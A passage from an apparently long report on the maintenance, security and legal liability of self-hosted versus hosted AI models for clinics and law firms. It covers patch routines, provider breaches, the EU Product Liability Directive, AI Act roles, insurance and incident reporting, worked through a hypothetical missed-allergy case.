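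A practice that updates once a month installs a repair an average of 15 days after its release. A solo accountant cannot install repairs within hours, especially on holiday, but can take the server off the internet, which makes delays matter much less.

### Providers have breaches too

Vendors employ people to install repairs at night, but they also attract attackers because they hold many customers' data. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier et al., 2026) lists a breach at Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, among the incidents from a few weeks in autumn 2026. The breach affected Notion, Uber and the coding tool Cursor. Cooley describes such hosts as an alternative for organisations that want an open-weight model without running it themselves.

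Nanos and colleagues also report that several providers were not honouring zero data retention (ZDR), and that OpenRouter, which passes requests to many model providers, removed 125 services it had listed as having ZDR. This strengthens the case for local models more than the breaches do. Critics had argued that customers could not check whether a provider deleted their data, and some providers had apparently not kept their promise to do so. The report does not accuse the largest developers, so lawyers have most reason to be careful with small hosts and with services that choose a host automatically.

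Hosted tools can also be left open by mistake. In November, researchers found 35,578 apps built with the AI model Grok that anyone could use without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). Some exposed internal data, including data from the social network X.

These incidents do not show whether hosted or self-hosted systems suffer more breaches per customer. A practice without IT staff is probably safer with a carefully vetted provider than with its own internet-accessible server. A machine with no network connection is safer than either against outside attackers.

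### Faults in the model itself

Suppose a British law firm uses a local model to extract deadlines from leases, and the model reads 03/04/2027 in the American order, as 4 March instead of 3 April. Updating the serving software will not help, because the error comes from the weights. Nobody outside the firm will notice the error, because nobody else sees the answers.

The firm has three ways to repair this fault. The cheapest is a filter, a short program that marks every date with two possible readings. The firm could also train the model further on corrected leases, but in the dental study by Chuang and colleagues, further training ruined one model while improving another. Or the firm could switch to newer weights, if the developer has published any, and test whether the new model reads dates correctly without making new mistakes elsewhere.

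The developer cannot find or repair faults in the firm's copy of the model. SentinelLABS points out that anyone can copy, compress or retrain downloaded weights and build them into systems the developer never sees. The developer therefore has no list of users to warn, even about a serious fault. Such a fault could affect many offices at once, because nearly half of the servers in the study ran models in the same compressed format.

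A provider can repair a fault, such as misreading dates, for all its customers in one evening, but the new version might start to miss break clauses, which let a tenant end the lease early. Some providers let business customers stay on a particular version, but only until the provider retires it. A firm with its own copy still has the date fault, but knows about it and can check every date. For repetitive work such as extracting clauses, a familiar fault is often easier to manage than a new one.

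A firm can test a local model once and then rely on it only while everything around the model stays the same, and security updates change the serving software. An update may alter how much text the software passes to the model or how it formats the prompt, so the firm has to repeat its test after each one. If an update makes the model miss one in 50 of the clauses it used to find, a firm that tests with 20 clauses will overlook the problem about two times out of three. With 150 clauses, it would notice about 95% of the time.

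### A month's work for a small practice

The table sets out a routine for one machine that several people use. The times are rough estimates.

| Task | What it involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates | Operating system, graphics driver, serving software and add-ons; keep the old version in case the new one fails | 1 hour |
| Repeat the test | Run the same 150 clauses and compare the answers with last month's | 1 hour |
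| Look for faults in the model | Read the developer's page and users' reports; note any newer version | 30 minutes |
| Check accounts | Remove people who have left; look for logins at odd hours | 30 minutes |
| Check that the server is closed | Try to reach it from a phone on the mobile network; look for unknown models in its list | 15 minutes |
| Check the backup | Restore one file | 15 minutes |

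This comes to three and a half hours a month, or 42 hours a year. If the lawyer who does it could otherwise bill €150 an hour, the work costs €6,300 a year, not far below the €8,000 price of the graphics card. A contractor might do it for less, but would have to accept the same secrecy terms as any other outsider with access to the machine.

Outside the monthly routine, someone has to subscribe to each program's security announcements and act the same day if a critical flaw affects an online machine, partly because a late update may raise questions of liability. If no fix exists, as with LMCache in October, that person should switch off the affected component, or the whole server, until one is available. A practice that cannot promise this should keep the machine offline and bring in updates on a USB stick, after checking that they come from the developer.

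## Who answers for errors made by a self-hosted model

Even a well-maintained model will give some wrong answers, and eventually one will harm a patient or client. The professional and their employer usually answer for that harm wherever the model runs. Running it in-house mainly affects whether anyone else also has to pay.

### One missed allergy

In a hypothetical case, a clinic in Budapest uses AI to summarise the letters that hospitals send about new patients. One twelve-page letter mentions a penicillin allergy on page nine, but the summary leaves it out. A doctor who reads only the summary prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction, spends a week in intensive care and can't work for three months. The losses come to €120,000. Such an omission is realistic, since the best local model in the dental study by Chuang and colleagues missed about a fifth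 of the items that dentists had marked.

Suppose the clinic subscribes to a hosted documentation service, whose supplier sends each letter to a model that a large AI company developed and runs. Suppose instead that the clinic's IT employee has downloaded an open-weight model and written a short program that gives it the letters and files the summaries in patients' records.

| Party | Hosted model | Local model |
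|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Owes the patient reasonable care | The same |
| Clinic | Answers for the doctor; has to choose and use the tool sensibly | The same, and may also count as the tool's manufacturer |
| Software supplier | Owes the clinic what the contract promises; may owe the patient compensation without fault | None |
| Provider that runs the model | Has a contract with the supplier, not the clinic; may be liable to the patient as maker of a component | None |
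| Developer | The same company as the provider | Owes the clinic almost nothing under the licence; liability to the patient is uncertain |

A doctor who prescribes penicillin without asking about allergies has probably been careless, whatever the AI-generated summary contained. ABA Opinion 512 likewise leaves lawyers responsible for work they do with AI. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* describes businesses as accountable for what third-party AI tools produce, and Holland & Hart's *When AI Decisions Allegedly Cause Harm, Who Bears the Risk?* warns that "outsourcing the technology does not outsource the liability". The patient can therefore claim from the clinic whether it hosts the model itself or uses a provider's.

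### Compensation without proof of fault

From 9 December 2026, the patient may also have a claim that doesn't depend on anyone's carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective products. It covers software that runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its purpose and foreseeable use. A notice telling doctors to check every summary would not by itself protect the supplier, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

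In the hosted case, the supplier is the manufacturer, and the AI company may be liable for a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full €120,000 from either. Neither can reduce that claim by arguing that the doctor should have read the letter, though national law may let them recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards. The supplier might argue that a summary is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. This argument seems weak because the patient's complaint is about the program that produced the summary, but the courts have not yet decided.

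The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works.

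The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. If a law firm's AI misreads a lease and the client misses a deadline, the client has no claim under the directive, wherever the model ran. It is therefore relevant to doctors choosing between hosted and local AI, but it hardly affects lawyers, bankers and accountants.

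A proposed AI liability directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The gaps this left are under debate again, partly because of recent incidents with AI agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right argued that the EU already had enough regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

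EU countries have until 9 December to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. People normally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until their country has adopted it, so a patient in Madrid may have to wait for Spain to do so. The new rules also apply only to products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

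### When the clinic is the manufacturer

The European Union directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. heise online's *Update for liability law* reports that Germany's draft keeps this exemption. The exemption may not cover the model that the clinic downloaded. Under the directive's description, open-source software has openly shared source code, and anyone may use, change and pass it on. But Cooley notes that open-weight licences often limit commercial use or forbid customers from using the output to train competing models. A model with such a licence probably does not qualify for the exemption.

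The developer's motives also affect whether the exemption applies. A university that publishes a model for research probably acts outside a commercial activity. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to the exemption, because supply can be commercial under the directive even when it is free. The exemption may therefore protect fewer developers of popular open-weight models than its wording first suggests.

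Even without the exemption, the patient would struggle to recover compensation from the developer. The developer could argue that it released a general-purpose model and never offered it for clinical letters, or that the fault lay in the clinic's program. If the developer is in China or the United States and the clinic downloaded the model directly, there may also be no importer in the EU to claim from.

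The patient may have a better claim against the clinic itself. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". The clinic's IT employee wrote a program that processes every letter and writes to patients' records, which looks much more like developing a product than using one. If the employee had only installed a chat program and the doctor had pasted the letter into it, the clinic would probably be just a user. The directive sets no clear threshold between the two.

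If the clinic is the manufacturer, it may be liable even if it tested the tool carefully and the fault came from the free model inside it. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into its own product can be liable for a defect in that software, while the people who wrote the software are not. Public hospitals may also be liable, because the directive can cover products made for a publicly funded service.

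Further training can also make the clinic a manufacturer, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its maker's control and then puts it into use counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product-safety rules set no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original maker did not foresee and also makes the product more dangerous. Training a general chat model to extract allergies could meet both conditions. The clinic would escape liability if it proved that the fault lay in a part it hadn't changed. This is hard to show for a model whose weights may all have changed, though test results from before the training would help.

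If the clinic first uses its tool in January 2027, the new rules may apply to the tool while the old ones still apply to the model inside it, because the developer published the model a few months earlier.

A clinic can keep its letters in the building without becoming the manufacturer by buying a finished product from a company that installs an open-weight model on the clinic's server, tests it for medical letters and sells it under the company's own name. That company would be the manufacturer and could be liable for the free model in its product. For the patient's claim, who assembled and sold the system matters more than where it runs. The advantage is smaller if the seller is a two-person firm that could not pay €120,000.

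### Licences, caps and indemnities

The directive deals with what the patient can claim. What the clinic can recover depends on its contracts, and the open-weight licence gives it almost nothing. The Apache licence, for example, used for many open-weight models, supplies the work "as is", without warranties, and excludes most liability for damages. The clinic accepts those terms when it uses the model, but the patient never agreed to them, and the directive does not let a manufacturer use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person.

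The contract that comes with a hosted service may protect the clinic less than it appears to. Suppose the clinic pays the supplier €500 a month and the contract limits liability to a year's fees, as is common in the software industry. If the clinic compensates the patient, it can recover at most €6,000 of the €120,000 from the supplier. Some contracts also include an indemnity, a promise to cover claims that other people bring against the customer, but AI companies often limit it to copyright claims, which would not help here. Cooley points out that self-hosted models may come with no indemnity at all, either for copyright or for inaccurate or harmful output. A clinic can still use an open-weight model under a contract if another company hosts it, and that company may offer some protection.

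The supplier may still owe more than the cap, because the directive lets a person who takes over the patient's rights by law or contract bring the patient's claim. If the clinic's insurer pays the €120,000, it may be able to pursue the supplier in the patient's place for the full amount. The supplier would presumably argue that the clinic's contract still limits the claim. If the insurer wins, the main loss from building a local tool is the chance to pass the bill to a company that can afford it, not the €6,000.

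### Whether the insurer pays

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies, according to Fenwick. More insurers now specify how their policies treat AI, most often by excluding risks. General liability policies usually cover accidents such as a fall in the waiting room, so this exclusion matters less to a professional than the terms of their malpractice policy.

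Malpractice insurers in the United States seem to have been slower to exclude AI, at least for lawyers. Sean Burke, a broker quoted in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, says the vast majority of law firms' professional liability policies have no express AI exclusion. But Utah State Bar's *Insurance Coverage Issues for Lawyers in the Era of Generative AI* warns that a lawyer who deliberately accepts AI output without checking it might still trigger a policy's exclusion for intentional acts. Coverage is also less certain when a firm offers an AI tool, such as a chatbot, directly to clients or the public.

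A clinic that builds its own tool may also have a gap in its insurance. Malpractice insurance covers professional mistakes, and an insurer could argue that a manufacturer's liability without fault is a different risk. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new directive. A clinic could start by sending its insurer a one-page description of the tool and asking for written confirmation that the policy covers claims against the clinic as the tool's manufacturer.

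### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems and fines for breaking them, but it doesn't compensate patients. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and, under its own name, puts it on the market or puts the system into use. The term does not mean the company that runs a model for customers. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

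In the hosted case, the supplier is the provider of the documentation service under the Act, the AI company is the provider of the model, and the clinic is a deployer. When the clinic builds its own tool, it is probably both provider and deployer.

This matters mainly if the system is high-risk. The clinic's tool would be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which is plausible for software that informs treatment. A bank's system for deciding consumer loans would normally be high-risk too, but a law firm's lease summariser would not. Under Article 25 (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A clinic could repurpose a hosted chatbot in this way as easily as a downloaded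 model.

A separate test applies to the model itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that further trains someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if that training uses more than a third of the original training compute. No small practice will come close to that threshold. In Demir's citation study, further training took 90 minutes on one graphics card. Even if the original developer had used 1,000 such cards for only one day, the threshold would be more than 5,000 times the compute used in the study.

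So a clinic can train a model and be the provider of its own tool without being the provider of the model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that, below the one-third threshold, the Commission's guidelines don't specify who must ensure that the changes comply with the Act. When CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* came out in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk system. The Act also exempts open-source model developers from some duties to document their models and inform the organisations that build on them, so a clinic that builds on such a model may have less information for its own paperwork.

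The clinic has time to prepare, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk rules. According to Cooley, they will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. After that, breaking them could also count against the clinic in court, because the Product Liability Directive requires judges to presume that a product is defective if it fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

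### Who has to report the error

If nobody tells the model's developer about the missing allergy, other clinics may keep making the same mistake. American laws on reporting AI incidents would not help, because they require reports from developers, not clinics. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours from such developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time.

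These laws cover incidents such as someone being hurt because a developer lost control of a model. One omitted allergy would not count, and the developer of a downloaded model wouldn't hear about it anyway. The hosted AI company probably wouldn't either unless the clinic complained, because its misuse classifiers are designed to detect attacks, not missing facts.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will impose the clearest European duty on users. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A clinic using a hosted model would report to its supplier, but a clinic running its own model is the provider under the Act, so it would report to the authorities itself. Neither duty requires the clinic to inform the developer of a model it downloaded. American hospitals already have to report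 serious injuries from medical devices to the manufacturer, but this is little use if the hospital built the tool.

The clinic can still report voluntarily, and should. It can send the developer an invented letter that produces the same omission, so the report contains nothing about the patient.

### Reconstructing the error

Supporters of local models can fairly argue that a local error is easier to reconstruct. The clinic has the hospital's letter, the model file and the program, so it can run the summary again. Suppose the IT employee had limited the model's input to 6,000 tokens. By the CCBE's estimates, a Hungarian page might take about 750 tokens, so the model would have received at most the first eight pages, without the allergy recorded on the ninth. The clinic could discover this in an afternoon, and would then know that the error was its own.

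If the cause is random variation, one rerun will probably not reproduce the error. With a model that omits the allergy in 3% of runs, the clinic would need about 100 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. It could do these overnight on a local machine, but with a hosted model it could do them only while the provider still offered that version. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible for it, and the provider may well have retired the version before a claim is filed. Under zero data retention, the provider also has no copy of the original request, though the clinic or the supplier may have kept one.

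Good records help the patient as well as the clinic. A court can order the clinic to disclose its test results, and if the clinic does not, the court must presume that the tool was defective. The clinic can still delete its prompt log after 30 days, which is safer for confidentiality, because the letter and the summary are already in the patient's record. It needs to note which version wrote each summary, and keep the model file, the settings, the old serving software and the test results. Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after a product first goes into use, so a clinic that built its own tool has reason to keep all of this for at least ten years after it stops using the tool.
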